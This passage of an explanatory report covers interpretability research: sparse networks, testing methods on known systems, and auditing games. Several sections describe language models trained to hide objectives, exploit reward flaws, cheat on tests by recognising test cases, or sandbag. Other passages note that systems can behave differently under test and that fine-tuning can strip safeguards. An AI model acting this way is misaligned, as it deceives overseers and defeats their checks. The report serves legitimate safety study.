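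Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. It treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 symbols they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close a long enough nested list with one bracket instead of two. They were right, and the same trick worked on dense networks of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unexpected failure is much more convincing than one that only fits behaviour people already knew about.

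These were favourable examples, because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit was much more entangled than the one for quotation marks. Its components had more than 280 connections to the rest of the network, and some components that the researchers left out of their account had another 1,217. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

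*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in dense networks.

Sparse networks are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense networks of similar ability. Better methods might reduce this, but the researchers think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so leading commercial models probably won't be built this way. They also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Making a sparse network larger without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but at a fixed size, improving one worsened the other.

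They hope that sparse networks will help to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. Doing the same with a signal for whether a line of Python should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

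## Testing methods of analysis on systems whose design is known

When researchers can't explain a network, it may have no explanation a person could follow, or they may have used the wrong methods. It is hard to tell which with an ordinary trained network, because nobody has the correct explanation to check their results against. Some researchers have therefore tested methods of analysis on systems that people already understand.

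### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Many neuroscientists hope that larger datasets will reveal how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the field's usual methods would explain a much simpler system for which they had perfect data, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers.

An earlier project had dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate ten seconds each of three old video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

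Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

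The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders, so a transistor can be essential to Donkey Kong alone without having been designed for that game. If Donkey Kong were the only game that subtracted one number from another while starting up, damage to the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to make no difference may serve instructions that none of the games needed in order to start.

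The other analyses also found patterns that were real but not very informative:

- A clustering algorithm sorted some of the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- A few transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it.
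- The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked a lot like brain signals, but they were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, it missed the effect in the other direction.
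- A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

None of this comes close to what an electrical engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts needed to carry it out, and then fetches the next one.

### Would better experiments have worked?

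Since students understand the chip, the methods must have been at fault, as Jonas and Kording acknowledged. They thought that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled the program, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Alex made similar progress on the Jane Street puzzle once he suspected MD5.

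In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster agrees that disabling transistors across the whole chip reveals little about how it works. He proposes building up from small parts instead. An experimenter would vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors and recognise the logic gates. Next, they would set the inputs of a small circuit, such as an adder, and read its output. Together with the wiring diagram, these results might explain the chip well enough to satisfy an engineer.

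This would probably work on the 6502. Two eight-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so an experimenter could test an adder on every one. But the experimenter has to know where the adder begins and ends. The parts of a chip have clear boundaries because people designed it in modules, and Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain can be divided in the same way.

People who study trained networks face this problem too. They know exactly what each neuron calculates, so Benster's first step is already complete, but they struggle to find groups of neurons that make sense together. They also rely heavily on *ablation*, disabling part of a network to see what changes, as Keane did with ARC's 432-weight network. The microprocessor study shows that ablation can reveal that a part matters for a task without revealing what the part does.

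### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to create test systems that are closer to modern AI. It describes a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Programmers write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

One of their programs works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it calculates:

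| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the question "is it an x?" into a layer of neurons that works as a lookup table. The fraction is an average over earlier positions, so Tracr assigns it to an attention unit. The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one holds the answer to the question, and one holds the fraction. Each number has a dimension that nothing else in the network uses.

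Another program sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0. A second attention unit then moves each number to its position.

If an analysis of such a network doesn't find these steps, the method has failed, and the researcher can see which ones it missed. A compiler can also produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes training another model on such pairs to translate weights back into programs.

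Compiled networks are unusually tidy, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress, for example, the 14 numbers into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition, much like the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied. But compression doesn't change the rest of the structure, and components that were entirely zero stay zero.

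### Training a network to follow a known design

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used compiled networks as templates for training new ones. They assigned each part of the template to a part of the new network, then trained the new network to respond as the template did when they swapped activations between inputs.

Suppose the template is the program for counting x's. Running it on "aaaa" gives 0 for "is it an x?" at every position. If someone copies those zeros into a run on "xacx", the fractions all become 0, even though the text contains two x's. The new network's fractions must also become 0 when the researchers copy activations into the part that is supposed to compute "is it an x?". If the fractions stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, the network must be computing them from information elsewhere.

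Earlier researchers had trained networks in which some parts had assigned roles, but the other parts could still affect the output. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in the unassigned parts during training and penalized any change in the output. The 16 main networks in their collection of 86 passed tests of both the assigned and unassigned parts perfectly on inputs held back from training. Their weights also looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks than those of networks compiled from code.

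Researchers compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which also relies on gradients, did badly, but a refined version of it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

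So tests with known answers can separate methods that had looked equally good. But the ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They investigated the poor results and found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect. Methods that depend on gradients might do better on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks will not give faithful results on the best language models either, but this is less certain if small gradients caused the failures.

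The known answers may not be completely right either. When the researchers disabled, or ablated, parts by setting them to their average value, only those in the intended circuit affected the output. When they set them to zero instead, some parts outside the circuit affected it too. Gupta and colleagues note that this could mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

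Making more of these networks is also hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. One didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also extends the collection to test how well language models can explain what the parts of a circuit do. The test covers 84 circuits with 163 labelled components.

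A method that works on these networks may not work on an ordinary language model. Each network does one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition, while a language model uses shared neurons to perform a huge number of tasks. Every circuit also started as a short design that a person could read, and training without such a design may not produce circuits as neat.

### Two networks trained on secret rules

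Stephen Casper, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought interpretability researchers were choosing problems that were too easy. Filan (2023) interviewed him about a benchmark he helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" planted in a network. Casper also set two public challenges. In each, he invented a rule for labelling inputs 0 or 1, trained a small network on the labels, and asked people to work out the rule from the network.

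One network took images of handwritten digits as input and learned to label new images with about 96% accuracy. Two researchers solved it at a weekend hackathon. They plotted the activity of a layer of 200 neurons, and the points formed a V. Casper had supplied a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint, and its point lay at the far end of one arm. The negative of that picture, with light and dark reversed, matched the direction of the other arm.

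The rule labeled an image 1 if it was similar enough to either the picture or its negative, and 0 otherwise. To measure similarity, the solvers subtracted 0.5 from every pixel of the picture, multiplied each result by the matching pixel of the image, and added up the products. A very high or very low total meant a label of 1. This formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, and Casper confirmed that the solvers had found his rule.

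They also explained how the network applied it. Of the 200 neurons, 48 detected the picture, 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing useful. The solvers first tried to disable the 31 by setting them to zero, but zero was not their resting value, so the change pushed almost every image towards a label of 1. When they instead set each of the 31 to its lowest normal value, the network did no better than chance on images that resembled the negative, but its labels for images that resembled the picture hardly changed.

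The other network was a transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's rule produced a pattern of bands and curved shapes on a grid of all 12,769 pairs. The same two researchers found that the network had mostly memorised this pattern in a compressed form. The network gave each number two scores, added the corresponding scores for the two inputs, and answered 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. This description matched about 91.5% of the network's answers.

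They could not recover Casper's rule, and they argued that nobody could find it in the weights because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution and agreed that they had explained much of the network, but he thought the result should make people less optimistic if they hope to learn new facts about the world by studying what networks have learned. He also wanted to know why the network made its mistakes near the curved edges of the pattern.

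Knowing the rule behind the labels did not tell Casper how the network worked. A compiled network contains its program because the compiler put it there, but a trained network only has to give the right answers and could do so without following the rule.

### Four ways to count letters in one network

David Bau's research group has published similar puzzles as monthly challenges based on small networks (Bau Lab, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, 2026). The April puzzle, *Max of List* (Bau Lab, 2026), contained two transformers that find the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy. One of them reads each number from 0 to 99 as two digits, so it also has to combine the digits. Like ARC's AlgZoo networks, the puzzle networks learned simple tasks from data rather than being built to a design.

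In May the group released a transformer with 9,600 weights, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026). It reads ten letters from a to j and counts how many different ones there are. A programmer would treat all ten letters alike, perhaps by ticking each one off a list. According to a solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the network divides the alphabet into four groups and handles each in a different way:

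| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | One attention unit looks for b and adds 1 if it finds it. |
| f | Another unit does the same for f, but looks at g, d or h if f is absent. |
| a, d, g, h | Each letter leaves a mark on most of the positions after it, and a third unit reads the collected marks near the end. |
| c, e, i, j | A fourth unit favours low counts by default, and each of these letters weakens that effect. |

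For "abacafffff", the network would therefore reach 4 by counting a, b, c and f in four separate ways.

The solver tested this by disabling the four units in turn. Without the unit for a group, the network was wrong on every input that contained letters from that group and on no others. Its count also fell by roughly the number of different letters from that group. This is much stronger evidence than the game results from the microprocessor, because the solver chose inputs that separated one calculation from the others, as Jonas and Kording had recommended.

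The network has an explanation that people can follow, although its division of the alphabet looks arbitrary, and a network trained from different starting weights might well divide it differently. Anyone who had looked only for the algorithm a programmer would write might have concluded that the network was incomprehensible.

### Finding behaviours planted in language models

Researchers can plant a particular behaviour in a large language model and ask other people to find it, even though nobody can supply a complete design for the model. They call this an auditing game. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective. In another game, investigators who could only send the models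 prompts and read the replies (black-box access) could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI investigator, which starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They also trained every version not to admit to its behaviour.

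The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the version it was auditing, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows its average success rate with some of the tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
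| A second model gets the audited model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model chooses opening words for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations that are meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with some versions and made results worse with others. Where researchers had planted the behaviour through made-up documents about the model and used the milder training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the tougher training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. No tool helped much with the hardest versions, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had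 the tougher training.

Looking inside a model may still be useful, because the investigator often wasted good evidence. One version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A white-box tool found features related to the format of programming contest problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and didn't guess what the model was doing. The investigator also misread some black-box evidence, mistaking clear descriptions of a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation for signs of flattery. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

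White-box tools helped in particular cases. One version was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts by chatting, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features. But two of the black-box tools did even better, with 15 out of 16.

*Pando* (2026) may explain why black-box tools do so well. It trained language models to follow known decision trees. Some models also learned to explain their decisions honestly, and questioning those models worked at least as well as any white-box method. White-box access helped only when the method isolated the features the decision depended on. A model that describes its own behaviour accurately is therefore a poor test of whether anyone can read its activations.

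Tests with planted answers also need protection against leaks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, looks for flaws planted in models that make medical predictions. It can run code that queries a model, so an error message could easily reveal the part of the program that adds the flaw. The researchers hid those details, recorded every query, and checked for attempts to look inside the query tool.

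Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that arises during ordinary training could be more spread out. The tool that had their models continue texts worked best on the models trained on documents, and it closely resembled that training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar method to compare interpretability tools and says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

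### More than one explanation can fit

Knowing the answer also makes it easier to overlook that a network may have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that incompatible explanations can fit the same network. The XOR network from the start of this report shows how this can happen even with only two neurons between the inputs and output.

That network calculates h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ counts the inputs that are on and h₂ is 1 only if both are on. We can also write the output as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂. The part in brackets is 1 whenever at least one input is on:

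| Inputs | h₁ (count) | h₂ (both on) | h₁ − h₂ (at least one on) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So we could say that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are, or that it checks whether at least one is on and subtracts 1 if both are. Swapping activations between inputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, can't show which account is right. If we take the value of "at least one on" from the inputs 0, 0 and keep "both on" from 1, 1, the second account predicts an output of 0 − 1 = −1. To make this swap, we have to set h₁ to 1 and leave h₂ at 1, and the network does output 1 − 2 = −1, but the first account also predicts this.

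Large networks often represent a concept with a combination of neurons, so it wouldn't be a good general rule to prefer accounts like the first, in which a single neuron holds the count.

In this example the choice hardly matters, because both accounts make the same predictions, even when we change the activations. It matters more when two accounts agree on every tested input but differ on others. A researcher can then look for an input where the accounts disagree, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that their network would close a long nested list incorrectly.

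Researchers have had a longer dispute about networks trained on group operations, such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles of five cards. One team concluded that the networks represent the shuffles as matrices and multiply the matrices. Another team, studying the same kind of task, concluded that the networks sort the shuffles into related sets, called cosets. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments, so when one explanation passes its tests, a different one might pass them too.

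### Why finding a circuit can be intractable

Even if a network has one clear explanation, finding it may take too long. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of components that might form a circuit. Testing them all at a billion sets a second would take about 40 trillion years. Disabling one component at a time takes only 100 tests, but it can miss important components. If two components can each do the same job alone, disabling only one of them has no effect.

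A problem with a large number of possibilities can still be easy if there is a shortcut. But Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case, which means no method can solve every case efficiently under standard assumptions.

A simple example shows why such results hold. Someone could build a network of logic gates that checks its input against a long list of conditions, with a final neuron that switches on only if the input meets them all. Disabling that neuron changes the network's behaviour only if such an input exists. A method that could always tell quickly whether a neuron ever matters could therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem, including the one that defeated Alex's software. Alex could have used it to find a text that worked by choosing one letter at a time and checking after each choice that the output could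 still be 1. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

But a worst-case result shows only that some networks are hard to reverse-engineer, and the networks people want to understand may not be among them. Jane Street's designers had to build their MD5 network by hand, and gradient descent would have been very unlikely to find it. Training tends to find mechanisms that it can improve gradually, which can leave regularities that make a search easier, like those that helped Park put the shuffled network back in order.

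Researchers can also simplify the question by looking for the parts that matter for typical inputs rather than for every possible input, or by accepting a circuit slightly larger than necessary. Neither choice guarantees an efficient method, but both avoid some of the cases that make the general problem hard.

A small search doesn't guarantee an explanation either. ARC's 432-weight network has 16 neurons, which form only 65,536 possible sets. Within hours, a laptop could measure the network's accuracy with each set disabled. The results would show which neurons the network's accuracy depends on, but somebody would still have to work out what those neurons do.

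## What may be inferred from a system being opaque

When people can't work out how a system operates, they often draw conclusions that opacity alone doesn't support. Customers may suspect that the developer is hiding something. Engineers may decide that someone should have written the system by hand, or that rivals will struggle to copy it. An inspector may hope to judge its safety by testing the finished product, without knowing how it works.

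### Opacity as evidence of concealment

Suppose an inspector wonders whether a developer has hidden a function in a program that customers would object to. From experience with similar programs, the inspector puts the chance at 5%, and then finds that the program is opaque. How suspicious this is depends on how often ordinary programs are opaque too. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(hidden | opaque) = P(opaque | hidden) · P(hidden) / P(opaque)

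Say that 90% of programs with a hidden function are opaque, and so are 80% of those without one. The inspector might also look for a more telling feature, which 50% of programs with a hidden function have and only 1% of the others. For 1,000 programs, these made-up figures give:

| Finding | Among 50 programs with a hidden function | Among 950 programs without one | Chance of a hidden function, given the finding |
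|---|---|---|---|
| The program is opaque | 45 | 760 | 45 ÷ 805 = 5.6% |
| The program has the telling feature | 25 | 9.5 | 25 ÷ 34.5 = 72% |

Opacity barely changes the inspector's estimate, because it is only 1.125 times as likely in a program that hides something as in one that doesn't. The other feature is 50 times as likely. An inspector who looks for that feature and doesn't find it should lower the estimate to about 2.6%.

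Opacity can be stronger evidence of concealment in some kinds of system than in others. A large trained network is opaque whether or not anyone has hidden something in it, so its opacity should not change a 5% estimate that something is hidden. But a 20-line payroll script is normally easy to read. If such scripts were opaque 60% of the time when something was hidden in them and 3% of the time otherwise, finding one opaque would raise the estimate from 5% to about 51%.

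Missing names are weak evidence that somebody obfuscated a program, since most commercial developers ship compiled code without them. An opaque predicate is much better evidence, because programmers rarely write one by accident. But developers also obfuscate games to stop cheats, and other software to protect trade secrets, so an opaque predicate is weaker evidence of a function that customers would object to. Renamed variables, flattened control flow and opaque predicates in the same program may not be independent clues, because a single tool may have added them all.

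The most useful clues relate directly to the suspected function. Code that recognises an inspector's test setup and then changes what the program does would be hard to explain innocently. A false answer from the developer is usually stronger evidence than a refusal to answer, which may just protect a trade secret. Lenat's secrecy about EURISKO made people doubt its results, but the program did exist. Even a wrong account can be innocent, though, as the miscount of rules in Lenat's thesis on AM seems to have been.

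With neural networks, finding no clues may mean very little, since cryptography can make some planted backdoors practically undetectable.

### Would a hand-built AI be safer?

In *Resources for Chapter 2*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast modern AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". They argue that AIs violate many of the usual assumptions about human inventions. This contrast repeats the earlier distinction between grown and built systems, and may suggest that an AI written by hand would be safer.

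Nobody starts with the knowledge of a trained network that a programmer has of a program they wrote. The programmer decides what each part is for, can check a part before running it, and often knows what else will change if they alter it.

Yudkowsky made a stronger argument in 2008, when he debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on their blogs. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one, Yudkowsky describes talking to a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't be what makes the networks work. He added that people who build an AI without understanding it have no grounds for predicting that it will do any good, just as alchemists couldn't have explained why any particular recipe should produce gold.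 He thought only programmers with strong insight into intelligence could be precise enough to create an AI that remains benevolent as it improves itself.

On this argument, understanding is necessary for safety, but it may not be enough, and writing an AI by hand may not provide it. People wrote SHRDLU by hand, and parts of it were still too risky for most programmers to change. Jane Street's designers wrote their MD5 network by hand and left a bug in it.

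Hanson replied that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that mastering them requires learning those details. Yudkowsky answered that whether short, powerful insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time.

Steven Byrnes, who had objected to part of Wentworth's argument about labels, thinks the details are unavoidable. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), he asks whether the code that people write for a general AI would directly contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, the code would have to be enormously long, because there are many types of tires, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when muddy.

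After EURISKO, Lenat tried something like this with Cyc, a project to write down a huge amount of everyday knowledge by hand so that a program would eventually know enough to learn for itself. Hanson admired the plan but conceded in 2011 that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He thought it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

The alternative is to write a program that learns about tires from data. A comment on Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* points out that such a program might well be short and readable, but so was the learning algorithm behind GPT-3, a language model that Yudkowsky considers inscrutable. The unreadable part is what the algorithm has learned.

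Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion using more mathematics, although he calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He thinks that somebody could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that the algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg. It says that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself, where the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. To see why, take any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Then write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction:

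| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, a second program can run the predictor and output the opposite digit each time, so that the predictor is always wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to swap the digits. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself, and a predictor that can handle all sequences up to a high level of complexity has to be long.

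Wyeth also mentions that a file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, since any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If learning about the world is a kind of compression, then a very good learner's knowledge might look like noise to everyone else. His other mathematical reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which says that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. According to a commenter, the faster programs in the proof save time by replacing long calculations with stored tables of answers, which don't show how the answers were worked out.

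These arguments make unreadable content likely but don't prove it inevitable. Legg's theorem requires success on *every* sequence, including ones designed to defeat the predictor, and recognising tires is a less adversarial problem. Trained networks are also some way from maximum compression. Park found enough regularity in one network's weights to put its shuffled layers back in order, and Nanda and colleagues found a short formula that explains much of another.

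Wyeth doubts that starting from a short algorithm would make an AI any safer once it had rewritten itself into noise. It may also be hard to see what a finished system is trying to achieve, even if its algorithm is simple. Language models are rewarded for predicting the next word during the main stage of their training, but a model may develop aims that differ from that simple objective. Wyeth suspects that simple algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and "hopefully much safer" algorithms, partly because their designers could choose the objective wisely.

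Another commenter thought an elegant, well-understood design could prevent particular failures, but warned that people who understand an AI may learn only how it is going to kill them. A third pointed out that understanding how an AI works also makes its abilities much easier to improve, which could make it more dangerous.

Hand-written code can still help, even when most of a system is trained. A few readable lines that limit a robot's motor speed work no matter what the network controlling the robot has learned. But this approach only works for dangers that someone can state precisely and measure reliably, and nobody knows how to write an equally simple rule against manipulating people.

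### Copying without understanding

Copying a trained network can mean running its weights, imitating its answers or improving on its design. Opacity does little to prevent the first two.

A thief who obtains a model's weights and a program that can run them has an exact copy of the model. The copy includes any faults or planted behaviours, which the thief may have little chance of finding.

Someone without a system's weights can collect its answers and train another network on them. A commenter on the retrospective essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* (2023) describes hobbyists training versions of Meta's LLaMA model on texts generated by GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept secret. This method reproduces what a system does on typical inputs, but it can miss rare behaviour completely. Using it to copy Jane Street's MD5 network would almost certainly produce a network that answers 0 to everything,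 which would be correct for practically every text but useless for solving the puzzle.

Knowing why a design works helps in improving it. Naur's Group B had the annotated text of Group A's compiler and still proposed changes that would have ruined it. For trained networks, much of this knowledge is about the training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that even fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically needs precisely configured code and settings, which developers may have spent weeks or months choosing. The paper suggests that employees may be more likely than outside auditors to pass this tacit knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But a rival with stolen weights could also fine-tune them by trial and error, and might improve the model without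 understanding it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the related question of whether AI projects could use one another's advances. If they could, progress would spread across the industry; otherwise, a single project might get far ahead of the others.

Hanson expected advances to spread. He argued that new technologies begin in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then converge on standards, which help competitors understand and use leaked information. He also thought that AIs would improve mostly by accumulating content, by which he meant a system's small modular features, and that overall architecture would matter less. A project would need a long series of powerful insights to get far ahead through architecture alone. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

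Yudkowsky pointed out that AI developers could buy data but not ready-made learned content. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, he argued, each forms its own concept of it, and their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He thought this would be a problem even for two AIs running the same source code, and a much bigger one for AIs with different designs, so it would usually be easier to give a new system the data and let it learn from scratch. His argument was about combining what different systems have learned and doesn't imply that a whole system is hard to copy. In the same debate, he observed that more than one party can in principle use a good design, unless patents prevent it.

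The XOR network from the beginning of this report gives a simple example of the language problem. We can swap its two neurons, along with their biases and output weights, without changing what it does. One simple way to combine two networks is to average their weights, but averaging the original with the swapped version gives two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and each with an output weight of −0.5. The results are:

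| Number of inputs on | Original | Swapped version | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Averaging the weights of two networks that each do the task perfectly produces a network that fails at it. ARC's 16-neuron network has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings of its neurons, so two such networks trained separately would be very unlikely to have their neurons in the same order, even if they had learned the same method.

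Averaging two networks can work when they have the same starting weights and share their early training, because matching neurons then tend to do similar jobs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* cites this, and the wide reuse of parts of language and image models in new systems, as evidence that exchanging learned content has proved fairly easy. Several commenters disagreed. One said that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything, and another thought that the need for a shared starting point ruled out averaging for the vast majority of large language models. A third suggested that developers rarely combine language models because most have learned the same things from the same texts, so there is little to gain.

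Yudkowsky and Hanson both seem to have been partly right. Separately trained networks store what they learn in incompatible ways, as Yudkowsky expected, but common designs have made some exchange possible, as Hanson expected. Developers can connect an image model to a language model by training the connection between them, without being able to interpret either model. The main obstacle to combining networks is therefore incompatibility rather than opacity.

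### Judging safety from the finished system

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor send the system inputs and see its outputs. Black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work for any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

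That guarantee is limited to the cases that the inspector tries. Suppose that a system passes 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. So the inspector can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. But if people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. An attacker who deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures may also do much better than chance, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

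Casper and colleagues compare black-box access with two other kinds:

| Type of access | What the inspector gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to any input | Running standard tests and searching for harmful inputs by trial and error |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune, as well as the answers | Calculating which changes to an input will cause a failure, studying mechanisms, and looking for dormant abilities |
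| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, details of use and the developer's own test results | Tracing problems to data and decisions, and designing better tests |

Black-box access doesn't let an inspector test a system's parts separately. A chatbot may refuse dangerous requests because of its training, or because a separate program filters them out. The inspector sees the same refusal either way, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

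The difference matters because training can be a weak safeguard too. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all the safety measures built into a large language model. An inspector with white-box access can try this and find out what the model can do without them.

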